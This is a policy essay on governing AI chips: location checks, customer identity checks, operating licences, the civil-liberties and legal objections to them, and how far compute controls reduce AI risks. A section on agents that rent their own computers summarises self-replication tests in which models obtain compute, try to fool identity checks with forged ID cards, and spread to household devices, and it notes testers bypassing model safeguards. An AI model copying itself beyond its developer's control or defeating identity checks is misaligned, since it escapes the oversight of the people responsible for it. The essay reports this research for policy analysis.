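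Wide coverage makes evasion harder because it leaves fewer unlocked devices to turn to. Thieves in New York could take a Samsung phone instead, and miners could buy older cards. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) argues that unless every sufficiently powerful AI chip has the lock, an adversary will use one that doesn't.

Evaders' motivation matters most for locks that have to last. CNAS cites the iPhone's security module as a success, but Rohlf answers that anyone trying to defeat an export control would invest far more than people who want to install unapproved apps on a phone. The phone lock also has the advantage that the phone's owner wants it to work if the phone is stolen, whereas the owner of a smuggled AI chip may have bought it to break the rules.

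Five chosen cases can't establish a rule, especially since these became well known through public disputes or striking results. Anderson describes a case that doesn't fit the pattern. From 1996, printer makers put chips in ink cartridges so that their printers could reject refills and rival brands. Customers gained nothing from this and had good reason to evade it, yet the practice spread. SIM registration has also survived without much evidence that it works, because governments can make it compulsory. A control on AI chips could last for the same reason, whether or not it stopped any smuggling.

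## What are the civil-liberties objections?

If governments made a control on AI chips compulsory, as many have done with SIM registration, it would apply to people who have done nothing wrong. Critics fear that it would invade these people's privacy, restrict their speech and shut them out of their own machines. They also fear that it would give too much power to whoever grants permission, and that officials would use it for purposes nobody announced at the start.

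Most of the legal argument concerns the US Constitution. The Constitution would give little protection to Selat Compute in Johor, because its limits on searches generally don't cover foreigners' property abroad. A better test of the argument would be an American customer, such as a hospital group in Ohio that rents 1,000 H100s in a Virginia data centre to train a model on its patients' scans.

### What would the records reveal?

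A customer check would identify the hospital group, its owners and its bank. The records would show who was using a lot of computing power, but not why.

Telemetry, the operating data that chips report, would show when the group used the chips and how heavily. Records like those Nvidia keeps for 365 days could reveal that a training run began in March and ended six weeks later. An AI start-up's rivals would find this useful, though a hospital might not mind disclosing it. Inspecting the group's work could expose the scans themselves.

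Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would check the chips and how they would keep the information secure. They imagine the FBI recording chips' use and location in a national database. To prevent such intrusion, they would let firmware collect only limited information, such as whether a training run had passed a threshold, or snapshots of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). But a full snapshot is a copy of the developer's product. Models also sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so the weights of a hospital's model might contain traces of patients' records. A yes-or-no answer about the threshold would reveal far less.

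Location checks are the least revealing of these controls. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that advocates answer comparisons with the Clipper chip by pointing out that iPhones already have similar functions. Those functions mostly serve the phone's owner, whereas a check on smuggling does not. But an AI chip stays in a rack, so its location doesn't reveal a person's movements as a phone's does. The operators of secret sites have more to fear, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* includes the objection that tracking would expose sensitive locations.

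Heim and colleagues, who support controls on compute, accept that leaks become more likely when more people can see information about how compute is used. They would therefore limit what regulators may request.

### Does data lose its protection in the cloud?

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search someone's property. Courts consider an official's action a search if it violates an expectation of privacy that the person actually holds and that courts accept as reasonable.

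In Smith v. Maryland (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers have no legitimate expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give those numbers to the telephone company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Applied strictly, it would remove Fourth Amendment protection from almost everything people store with a cloud provider.

The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in Carpenter v. United States (2018). Police had obtained phone-company records showing which masts a suspect's phone had connected to, and therefore where he had been. The court held that police generally need a warrant for such records, because people can hardly avoid carrying a phone and the phone creates the records automatically, so they don't really volunteer the information. But appeals courts have continued to apply the doctrine to IP addresses, which identify connections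 to the internet, holding that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

A count of the chips the hospital used and the hours they ran seems closer to dialled numbers than to the location records in Carpenter. The hospital knows the provider keeps this count because it appears on the bill, and the count doesn't reveal where anyone has been. The scans are more like the contents of a call.

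### Lu's argument about a new backdoor

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that some forms of monitoring would revive the dispute over encryption backdoors. Its main example is the customer rule that BIS proposed in January 2024. The rule would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers training models that could help in cyberattacks, but the draft did not explain how to recognise such models.

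A provider could not identify a dangerous model from the amount of compute alone, because a dangerous model and a harmless one can be the same size. It might have to examine the model or its training data. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys. They also offer confidential computing, which isolates data inside the hardware so that the provider can't read it while the chip is processing it. A provider would have to build a way around these protections before it could inspect the work.

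The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a provider may examine its customers' files for its own reasons and report what it finds. But if it searches mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as a government agent. Lu draws on cases about child sexual abuse images. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. Partly for this reason, a federal appeals court held in United States v. Miller (2020) that Google had not acted as a government agent when it scanned a user's files.

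By analogy, Lu thinks a duty to report what a provider already knows would probably be lawful, but a duty to search training data would be much legally riskier. The big providers are not publicly known to examine customers' models, so if they started just as a new law took effect, they would find it hard to claim they did so for business reasons. They could point out that their terms already forbid some malicious uses, and a court might accept this.

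If software flagged the hospital's training run and no employee looked at it, officials who opened the data might learn more than the provider had. Appeals courts have split two to two in equivalent cases about images, over whether opening a flagged file goes beyond the company's own search and therefore requires a warrant.

Lu also has to show that customers can reasonably expect privacy in the cloud. She compares encryption to locking a briefcase, which courts have accepted as a sign that the owner expects privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never stopped the government from translating people's words. Lu replies that nobody can work out a strong key through study, the way they could learn a language. Kerr's objection also seems weaker here because the provider would open the data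 for the government, rather than the police deciphering something they had lawfully seized.

No court has settled the question for encrypted data in the cloud, and a provider's contract could affect the answer. One court held that a user had consented to searches by accepting Microsoft's terms, but an appeals court held in another case that an internet company's right to read emails did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google currently tell customers that they control their own data, which helps Lu's argument. But a provider could presumably change its terms to give clear notice of monitoring, so customers would be unwise to rely on the current wording.

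Lu accepts some monitoring. She expects courts to allow reports of customers' identities, payments, chip use and training times, and she favours chips that report how much computing is done and where, without revealing the data. She admits that regulators would learn less this way, since the facts that are easiest to measure are not always the best signs of danger.

### Is computing a form of speech?

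A government that licensed printing presses would restrict speech even if it never read what they printed. Access to a computer is not itself speech, but large computers may be similarly important for some research, because a scientist cannot test an idea about very large models on a laptop. Keith Ammon, a New Hampshire legislator quoted in Pluribus News' *Right to Compute Bills Push Back on AI Regulation*, said of a right to compute, "It's like the freedom of the press or the Second Amendment", which protects gun ownership.

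Campaigners can draw on two cases from the dispute over encryption exports. In Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice, a mathematician challenged rules that restricted the publication of his encryption code. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that programming languages can express ideas, as equations do, but it later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case. In Junger v. Daley (2000), brought by a law professor, another appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

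These cases protect less than campaigners might hope. Both were about publishing code, and neither gave anyone a right to the hardware to run it. Courts also distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only makes a machine do something. A rule on very large clusters would leave the scientist free to publish her program and test it on a smaller scale. An outright ban on large training runs would be harder to defend, because researchers can't use small models to study some effects of size.

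A cloud provider might have its own free-speech claim, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts allow compulsory business disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. Lu thinks requiring a customer's name or chip hours would meet this test. Requiring a provider's opinion on whether a model could help hackers might not, and courts would then review the requirement more strictly.

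Lu also argues, more ambitiously, that making a provider write decryption software would be compelled speech. Amazon, Microsoft and Google present encryption as part of their commitment to privacy, so requiring a backdoor would force them to contradict their own message. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 when it resisted the FBI's demand for help with an iPhone, but the courts never settled the question. Lu says an order affecting every customer would be even harder to justify than one about a single phone, because only a few customers might be training dangerous models.

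Her compelled-speech argument is less convincing than her argument about searches, which doesn't depend on treating the provider's engineering as a message. If a privacy promise turned every design rule that contradicts it into compelled speech, a carmaker could avoid fitting crash recorders by advertising that its cars keep no records. Several scholars also object that encryption software is often purely functional, and courts may agree.

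In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine challenges to AI regulation based on free speech, administrative law, and the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits state governments. They conclude that lawmakers can avoid these challenges by drafting carefully.

### Anonymity for journalists and dissidents

Suppose a journalist in an authoritarian country has thousands of leaked documents. She doesn't want to upload them to a chatbot company, so she rents two AI chips abroad for a week and runs a publicly available model on them. If the cloud provider has to verify and keep her name, a hacker or a bribed employee could use that record to connect her to the leak, and her own government might obtain it through a legal request. She might decide not to take the risk, and the public would then not learn what the documents contain.

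The 2024 draft rule could have affected a foreign journalist, because it would have required American providers to identify every foreign customer, however small. A check that began at 758 H100s would not affect her. Supporters can also correctly point out that most customers already identify themselves when they pay by card, but a journalist who takes precautions may find a provider that accepts less traceable payment, and a compulsory check would remove that choice.

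A location check on a rented chip would not identify her. An operating licence need not identify her either, if the data centre obtained it and the application named only the chip. But if she bought the two chips to keep the documents off other people's machines, she would have to apply for licences herself.

### Locked out of one's own machine

Right-to-compute campaigners object to needing permission at all. The State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* places computers in an American tradition of owning tools and experimenting with them without asking the state. The network is an alliance of free-market think tanks, but its argument could appeal to people of any party who have had a device disabled by its maker.

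An expiring licence also makes the chip's owner bear the consequences of official delay. Normally, a regulator has to issue an order to stop a lawful activity, and the owner can carry on until then. If an operating licence expires and the regulator hasn't responded to the renewal application, the chip stops, so an official could shut down a company by leaving its application unread.

Suppose the hospital group buys its 1,000 chips instead of renting them, and the regulator refuses new licences because it suspects that the group is training a dangerous model. If each licence lasts 11.6 days and the group has no spare licences, all the chips would stop within two weeks. Renting replacements at $2 an hour each would cost the group $48,000 a day. Over a six-month appeal, it would spend more than $8 million, even if it won.

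The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a chance to be heard. Nobody has tried a scheme that shuts off chips, so it is uncertain how much process the Constitution would require first. Export law, a possible model, gives companies few grounds besides the Constitution to challenge a decision, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the general statute on judicial review.

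On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer under investigation, and six other South-East Asian companies on its list of firms that exporters may not supply without a licence. The companies can no longer readily buy American chips, but the listing does not stop them using the chips they already have. With operating licences, the same decision could also close their data centres.

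Supporters of these controls reply that governments license aircraft and radio transmitters, and can ground or silence them, without abolishing private property. They argue that rules can satisfy due process if the procedure is fair. Regulators could let chips run during an appeal, but that wouldn't help in an emergency. These objections don't apply to a location check that leaves the chip running. Account checks also do less harm to chip owners, but a customer whose provider closes their account by mistake may need an appeal just as urgently.

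### Montana's right to compute

Montana was the first state to turn the ownership argument into law. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which Governor Greg Gianforte signed on 16 April 2025, rests on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. Under the act, the state may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

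This standard resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to laws. The government's interest must be of the highest order, and there must be no less restrictive way to achieve it. The act lists some qualifying interests, including action against fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances caused by data centres. It defines computing resources broadly enough to cover chips, software, networks and cryptography.

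If a Montana agency required anyone with 100 AI chips to hold an operating licence, an owner could argue that a simple register would be enough. The agency would then have to show why it needed a licence. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* presents this shift in the burden of proof as the main attraction of right-to-compute laws, because citizens would no longer have to prove that a technology was lawful.

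But the act binds only state and local government, so it would not stop the Chip Security Act, a BIS rule or a federal licensing scheme. The protection also covers only "lawful purposes", so Montana could still ban a particular use of computers. A later legislature could repeal the act or make exceptions to it.

A similar bill in New Hampshire did not become law. A committee backed it 15 to 0 and the House passed it on a voice vote in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute*. The Senate took it up in May, but the bill went to further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) also lists a proposed amendment to the state constitution, which would be harder to repeal than an ordinary law.

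Ohio and South Carolina also considered bills in 2026, according to the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, wants the state to follow. Montana's law, as enacted, requires only a risk-management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure, though the Center describes it as requiring a shutdown mechanism.

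Critics suspect that right-to-compute laws mainly protect large companies. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* notes that the laws are appearing while technology companies build huge data centres, and could make it harder for states and towns to regulate AI projects. Montana's act is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that brings together conservative state legislators and businesses. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* covers government actions including permits, local ordinances and state laws.

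Montana's exception for nuisances partly addresses this criticism, since a town could still act against a noisy data centre. But the critics seem right about where these laws would have the most effect. A company could use one in court to fight a state AI law. The laws would be little help to someone worried about locks on AI chips, because the proposals for those locks are federal.

### Who grants permission?

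A regulator that can refuse access to computing power can also grant it as a favour. Heim and colleagues concede that central control would create opportunities for corruption, and that companies might capture the regulator, so that it serves their interests instead of the public's.

Decisions about access to chips can become political. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but the suppliers had not yet delivered any. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, though the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies.

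When Huang resigned in November, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take him back, and it did so 11 days later. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions. The Commerce Department has said it followed proper procedure in the Megaspeed case. None of this proves that anyone approved chips in return for a favour. But the same department might run a licensing scheme, in which case it would decide every few days or weeks whether each chip could keep working, as well as whether it could be exported.

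Established companies might also gain an advantage without any corruption, because a large AI developer can employ lawyers and security staff to handle applications that a small laboratory may struggle with. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that the United States should lead the creation of an international agency to verify the use of compute. Bernabei and colleagues take this as evidence that leading developers would cooperate, but a sceptic could conclude that these developers expect the rules to hurt their rivals more. France's AI Commission made a similar complaint about the American executive order of 2023, saying it would strengthen American dominance by slowing AI development abroad.

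An authoritarian government could refuse chip licences to a university whose staff had criticised it, or search customer records for opposition groups. It could already do much of this by cutting off a data centre's electricity or giving orders to local cloud companies. A licensing lock would add more to its power over chips in other countries, where it has no police. A small country that imported all its AI chips might therefore worry even if a foreign democracy held the licensing key, since a later government would inherit it.

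Supporters can answer that a few companies already have great power over compute. Nvidia chooses whom to supply when chips are scarce, and cloud providers can close accounts under contracts they wrote. Public rules could restrain that power if the officials who apply them must give reasons and can be overruled. One proposed check on the executive is the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, according to The Standard.

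### How narrow rules widen

Within three years, BIS proposed using customer checks, which were meant to catch hackers, to collect reports on AI training as well. Export controls on chips expanded to cover certain gaming cards after only a year.

A rule with a fixed threshold can cover more customers over time even if nobody changes it. BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to 758 H100s but only 223 of the newer B300s, so customers need fewer chips to reach it as chips improve. Similarly, if the price of computing power halves every two to two and a half years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $10 million in about seven or eight years. A threshold set as a number of operations would by then apply to much smaller organisations. Officials could raise the threshold, but an agency has little reason to give up information it already receives.

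Some critics expect the rules to extend to home computers. In a 2024 reply to Heim and colleagues, the security blogger Alec Muffett repeated his prediction that laws would soon limit how much computing power a person may have at home. The United States has passed no such law since then. The Chip Security Act excludes gaming cards and all chips inside the country.

Some controls have stayed narrow or shrunk. The government lifted most restrictions on encryption exports in January 2000, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI before its reporting duty for large training runs could spread to smaller ones. The duty to report child sexual abuse images is a better test of whether controls expand, because public pressure to extend it must be strong. Platforms still have to report only the images they find and don't have to search for them.

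That limit may have lasted partly because crossing it would hurt prosecutions. If Congress made platforms search their users' files, courts might treat the platforms as government agents and exclude evidence the platforms found without a warrant. A compulsory search of training data would raise the same problem. But officials would face no comparable penalty for lowering a compute threshold or adding a field to a customer form. The fear that controls will widen is therefore most realistic for small administrative changes, because each one seems too minor to oppose.

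### Which objections apply to which controls?

| Objection | Location check | Customer check | Operating licence | Inspection of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Mainly at sensitive sites | Yes, reveals who rents | Little beyond the chip and its use | Yes, may reveal data and code |
| Expression | Hardly | Yes, through lost anonymity | Yes, if it blocks research | Yes, and the provider may also object |
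| Ownership and due process | No, the chip keeps running | Only if an account is closed | Yes, fully | Only if the device can also stop the chip |
| Concentrated power | A little | Yes, over who may rent | Yes, over who may compute at all | Yes, through access to secrets |
| Widening of purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone could accept a location check and still oppose an operating licence, since most objections to licences do not apply to location checks. The exception is the concern that checks could lead to licences, because officials who already had a register of chips, and software running on each one, would find licences easier to introduce. Critics who expect this have a reason to oppose even a harmless check, but the same reasoning would count against almost any record of who owns a chip.

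### Where are the civil-liberties groups?

The groups that campaigned against the Clipper chip and Intel's serial number have been much less visible on AI chips. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology do not appear to have taken prominent positions on the Chip Security Act, though any of them may have commented without much notice.

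Other organisations have made the public case against the bill. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares it with the Clipper chip, but is mostly about hacking and whether the checks would work. Trade associations have focused on cost and lost sales. Right-to-compute campaigners frame their case in terms of rights, but they have mainly worked in state legislatures, which cannot block federal controls on chips.

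The older groups may have more urgent work. The bill applies to chips outside the United States that mostly belong to companies, so it is hard to find an American whose rights it would violate. Representative Foster's planned bill on operating licences could affect Americans much more directly if it covered chips in the United States.

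## How much would control over compute reduce the dangers of AI?

Whether people should accept these intrusions depends partly on how much the controls would reduce the dangers of AI. That varies by danger, because some require tens of thousands of AI chips and others only a few.

The revoked executive order of 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. An H100 chip working at 40 per cent of full speed performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a developer would need about 32,000 of them to finish a run of that size in that time. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million.

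### A rival's armed forces

Some military AI takes very little compute. A program that recognises tanks in drone footage can run on a small processor inside the drone, and controls on data-centre chips won't stop anyone from building such a program. The controls matter more when an army wants to run thousands of copies of the best general model it can get, for example to find flaws in an enemy's software. With fewer chips, it would have to accept a weaker model or fewer copies.

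The United States limits China's supply through export licences and the November rule on renting, and location checks would help expose smuggling. But the number of chips Washington approves for sale could matter more than any of these. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 for Chinese buyers, more than six times the disputed estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. If all of them arrived, were as fast as an H200 and worked as one cluster, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in just over three days.

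The rule behind these approvals, published in the Federal Register (2026), caps each product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what the supplier ships to customers in the United States, so the cap rises when American sales rise. The rule's customer checks could also rely on a Chinese company to refuse to serve its own country's armed forces.

Operating licences would let Washington disable chips after they were sold, for instance if a war began. But a rival government that knew about the licences could run its military work on other chips, and it would have the laboratories to try to break the licensing mechanism. Compute controls can probably slow a rival's most ambitious military projects, but they can't keep it from having military AI.

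### Training by a group nobody has heard of

A group without its own data centre would find it hard to train a frontier model in secret. Few providers could rent it 32,000 H100s, and any of them would want to know who was paying $140 million. A customer check would require the provider to find out, and would give it a reason to refuse. An operating licence would also catch a group that had bought its own chips, as long as the regulator asked what they were for.

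American rules do little about this danger. The November rule applies to customers whose parent companies are in China and other restricted countries, and BIS never finished its 2024 proposal to identify all foreign cloud customers. If a Canadian company with unknown backers rented 5,000 H100s in Virginia, it could complete the 10²⁶ run in about 19 months, and no BIS rule would require the provider to find out who the backers were.

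A dangerous model may also take much less compute to train. The 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because a specialised model could be dangerous with a thousandth of the compute. About 32 H100s could train one in 90 days. A customer check that flagged groups using that many chips would also flag many university laboratories. Adapting a published model takes even less compute.

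### Misusing a finished model

None of the controls on chips would detect someone asking a chatbot for help with a weapon. The request uses a tiny share of one data centre's capacity, the chips are where they should be and have valid licences, and the company renting them is a legitimate AI developer.

The danger is real, though its size is uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet, though such a plan is still far from a weapon.

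The main obstacle to this kind of misuse is the developer's own safeguards, such as training the model to refuse. AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. This took ten minutes with one system, but it took experts more than seven hours with another released six months later.

Control over compute can help directly when misuse requires a lot of computing power. A hacker who wanted to run a thousand copies of a model against a thousand companies would need many chips, and a cloud provider could notice and suspend the account. For small-scale misuse, it can help only by delaying when many people can train or run a model capable of the harm.

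### Agents that rent their own computers

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with many steps, for example by using websites and running programs. If an agent copied itself to a machine that its developer didn't control, the developer could no longer simply switch it off. To do this, the agent would need to obtain its own weights, get money or compute, install itself, and keep running without anyone stopping it.

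AISI's *RepliBench* tests these abilities separately, using simulated banks and cloud providers. In the first results, from 2025, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on the hardest versions of nine. The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and choosing machines of the right size.

The AI agents failed completely at the identity check. To pass, an agent had to fool a simple know-your-customer (KYC) system with a photograph of a face and a matching picture of a false identity card. Many models tried to draw the card with basic graphics commands. AISI expected results to improve substantially because better image generators had come out since the test.

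The latest published figures cover 11 of the 20 kinds of task. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time by summer 2025. Models were still best at obtaining compute and money and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. These overall rates don't show whether any model could now pass the identity check. The tested models are more than a year old, so current ones probably do better.

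AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try to. As of December 2025, AISI had no evidence that any model had tried this without being told to.

An identity check is therefore a useful obstacle, but probably a temporary one. An agent that couldn't forge a card could pay a person to open an account, or steal someone else's. The check would also have to cover small customers, because an agent that needed a few dozen chips to run one copy of itself would never reach the 758-chip threshold in the November rule. A check strict enough to stop that agent would also identify a journalist who rents two chips to read leaked documents.

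A lock on the chips would add little at first, because the agent would be renting machines with valid licences. It could help later if the provider refused to close the agent's account, because a regulator could let the licences expire. But an agent may not need AI chips at all. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* reports Anthropic research which found that, in simplified tests, a model could spread to poorly secured household devices, which no chip control would reach.

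### A race that nobody can leave alone

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

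The letter asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate pause. It argued that the world may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) but lacks the technical and governance tools to do so (reported in Fortune, 2026).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no company can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Governments may be in the same position, or in a milder one where each would prefer to stop if it were sure the other had.

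The difference affects how much verification can achieve. In the milder case, proof that the other side has stopped is enough. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side would still be tempted to cheat, so verification has to detect cheating before the cheater benefits, and the other side has to be able to respond by resuming its own work or imposing a penalty.

### From a chip register to a verified pause

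Inspectors can count chips, which could help countries verify an agreement to limit AI training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each check that the other was not carrying out a large training run. The first step would be to find the chips. Each country would declare what it had, and inspectors would visit data centres to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Location checks could later replace some of the visits if the chips were secure enough.

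Tracking chips may be easier than searching for secret data centres, because new chips come from only a few factories, while a hidden building may be hard to find. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international register of chips, data centres and the factories. Some governments are beginning to collect such information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

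The next step, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, is to show that the declared chips are not doing forbidden work. A data centre keeps a record of its jobs, inspectors verify part of the record, and the operator shows that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations. At 40 per cent of full speed, a run of that size takes about 6.9 million H100-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. To show that no banned run took place there in that time, its operator would have to account for at least 14.7 million of those chip-hours, or about two-thirds.

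But if ten such data centres each accounted for 90 per cent of their time, the remaining 10 per cent across all ten would total 21.6 million chip-hours, enough for three forbidden runs. The inspectors would need to show that the ten sites had not worked together.

Inspectors could verify a record by rerunning some of the declared jobs and comparing the results. This would expose the operator's code and data, so both countries would have to trust the data centre used for the reruns. No such data centre exists yet. Limiting the connections between chips, as in RAND's fixed set, would be less intrusive. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips.

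With operating licences, the chips themselves would enforce the agreement, rather than relying on inspectors to check that promises are kept. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such licences in a "Compute Pause Button", along with caps on operations, a chip register and customer checks. During a pause, the regulator could keep issuing licences for running existing models and refuse them for large training runs. A basic licence can't distinguish between these uses, so the regulator would also need the limit on connections or a guarantee processor that inspects the work.

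Neither country would accept a lock that the other could secretly control. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one made by each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Neither side would then have to trust the other's processor. Both would still have to trust the sealed enclosure, though they could nest one side's enclosure inside the other's. With two processors, the security hardware might add 10 per cent to costs instead of 5.

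Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the methods they describe need years of research, but they think an agreement could work sooner because inspectors with enough access can do much of what the missing technology would. A pause in 2027 would therefore depend mainly on whether governments let inspectors in. The letter's signatories were right that the tools don't exist yet, but building them before a crisis would give governments a choice they now lack.

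### How quickly do compute needs fall?

All these controls assume that dangerous models need a lot of compute, but better training methods keep reducing the amount. Starting from the 32,000 H100s in the earlier example, the number of chips needed to match the same model in 90 days would fall as follows:

| Years from now | Compute needed falls threefold a year | Compute needed falls sixfold a year |
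|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10,700 | 5,300 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 890 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 |

If compute needs fell threefold a year, a Chinese company that wanted to match the model after three years would need 1,200 chips for three months, which is above the November rule's 758-chip threshold. But it could stay within the rule by using 757 chips for five months. At the sixfold rate, even a three-month run would fall below the threshold soon after the second year.

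Estimates of the true rate vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of skill at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The paper's plausible range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. At the slowest rate in that range, a developer would still need about 5,400 H100s after three years.

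A sixfold fall is slightly outside this range but still plausible. The study ends in 2023 and leaves out much of what developers now do after initial training, such as teaching models to work through problems step by step. A small developer can also save compute by training its model on answers from a larger one, though this only works if someone has already built the larger model. But some improvements may help mainly in very large runs, so a developer with a few hundred chips might see smaller gains than the average.

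Falling compute needs would be a particular problem for a long pause. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the legal limit whenever a model matches an earlier one's performance with less compute. If a treaty's limit started at 10²⁵ operations and compute needs fell threefold each year, after three years the limit would be what 120 H100s can do in 90 days. If they fell sixfold each year, it would be what 15 can do. Monitoring would grow from a few dozen companies to thousands of businesses and universities, the expansion that civil libertarians fear.

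### Many small data centres instead of one

Splitting a training run between sites weakens controls that rely on detecting large clusters. A restricted company that wanted 32,000 H100s today would need 43 unconnected foreign providers if each stayed under the November threshold, and nobody has shown that a frontier run can work across that many sites. But if the number of chips needed fell threefold each year, two providers would be enough after three years.

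Honest developers will mostly keep using a few large data centres because these are more efficient, but a state breaking a treaty would have a reason to spread its work across smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Seven such sites would be enough for the 10²⁶ run.

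A chip register works better than a threshold for each data centre when chips are divided among more buildings, because the register should still show where they went.

### Downloading what others have trained

Someone who wants a capable model may not need to train one, because some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can cheaply undo the training that makes such a model refuse dangerous requests, and the developer can't recall the model once it is released.

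AISI found in 2026 that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Control over who can train a model therefore does little to keep similar capabilities from anyone who can wait half a year and find a few dozen chips to run an open-weight model.

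Chinese companies made both models while the United States was restricting their access to chips. This suggests that the export controls haven't held China's developers back by years, at least in this area. The controls may still have had some effect. Without them, the developers might have been level with the Americans, and they may have used chips rented abroad, smuggled or bought before the controls began.

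A treaty that covered both the United States and China would also slow the open-weight developers. American controls alone can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model it has already trained.

### Chinese chips and old chips

An American lock works only in chips whose makers have to obey American law. China makes its own AI chips, and slower chips can do the same work in larger numbers. If a Chinese chip were a third as fast as an H100, the 10²⁶ run would take about 96,000 of them and probably use more electricity than the H100s would. The November rule limits what foreign factories can make for Chinese chip designers, but it doesn't limit factories inside China.

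Chinese chip production is a more serious problem for export controls than for a joint pause. Under a treaty, inspectors could count the chips leaving Chinese factories as well as TSMC's. Export controls give China a reason to build more factories, which could leave the United States with less influence over China's chip supply later.

Companies have also bought millions of AI chips that have no licence lock and will be in use for years. A lock in new chips can't stop a group that already owns enough of these older ones. One million H100s could perform about 31 runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time. As the compute needed to reproduce today's models falls, each old chip becomes more useful for that purpose.

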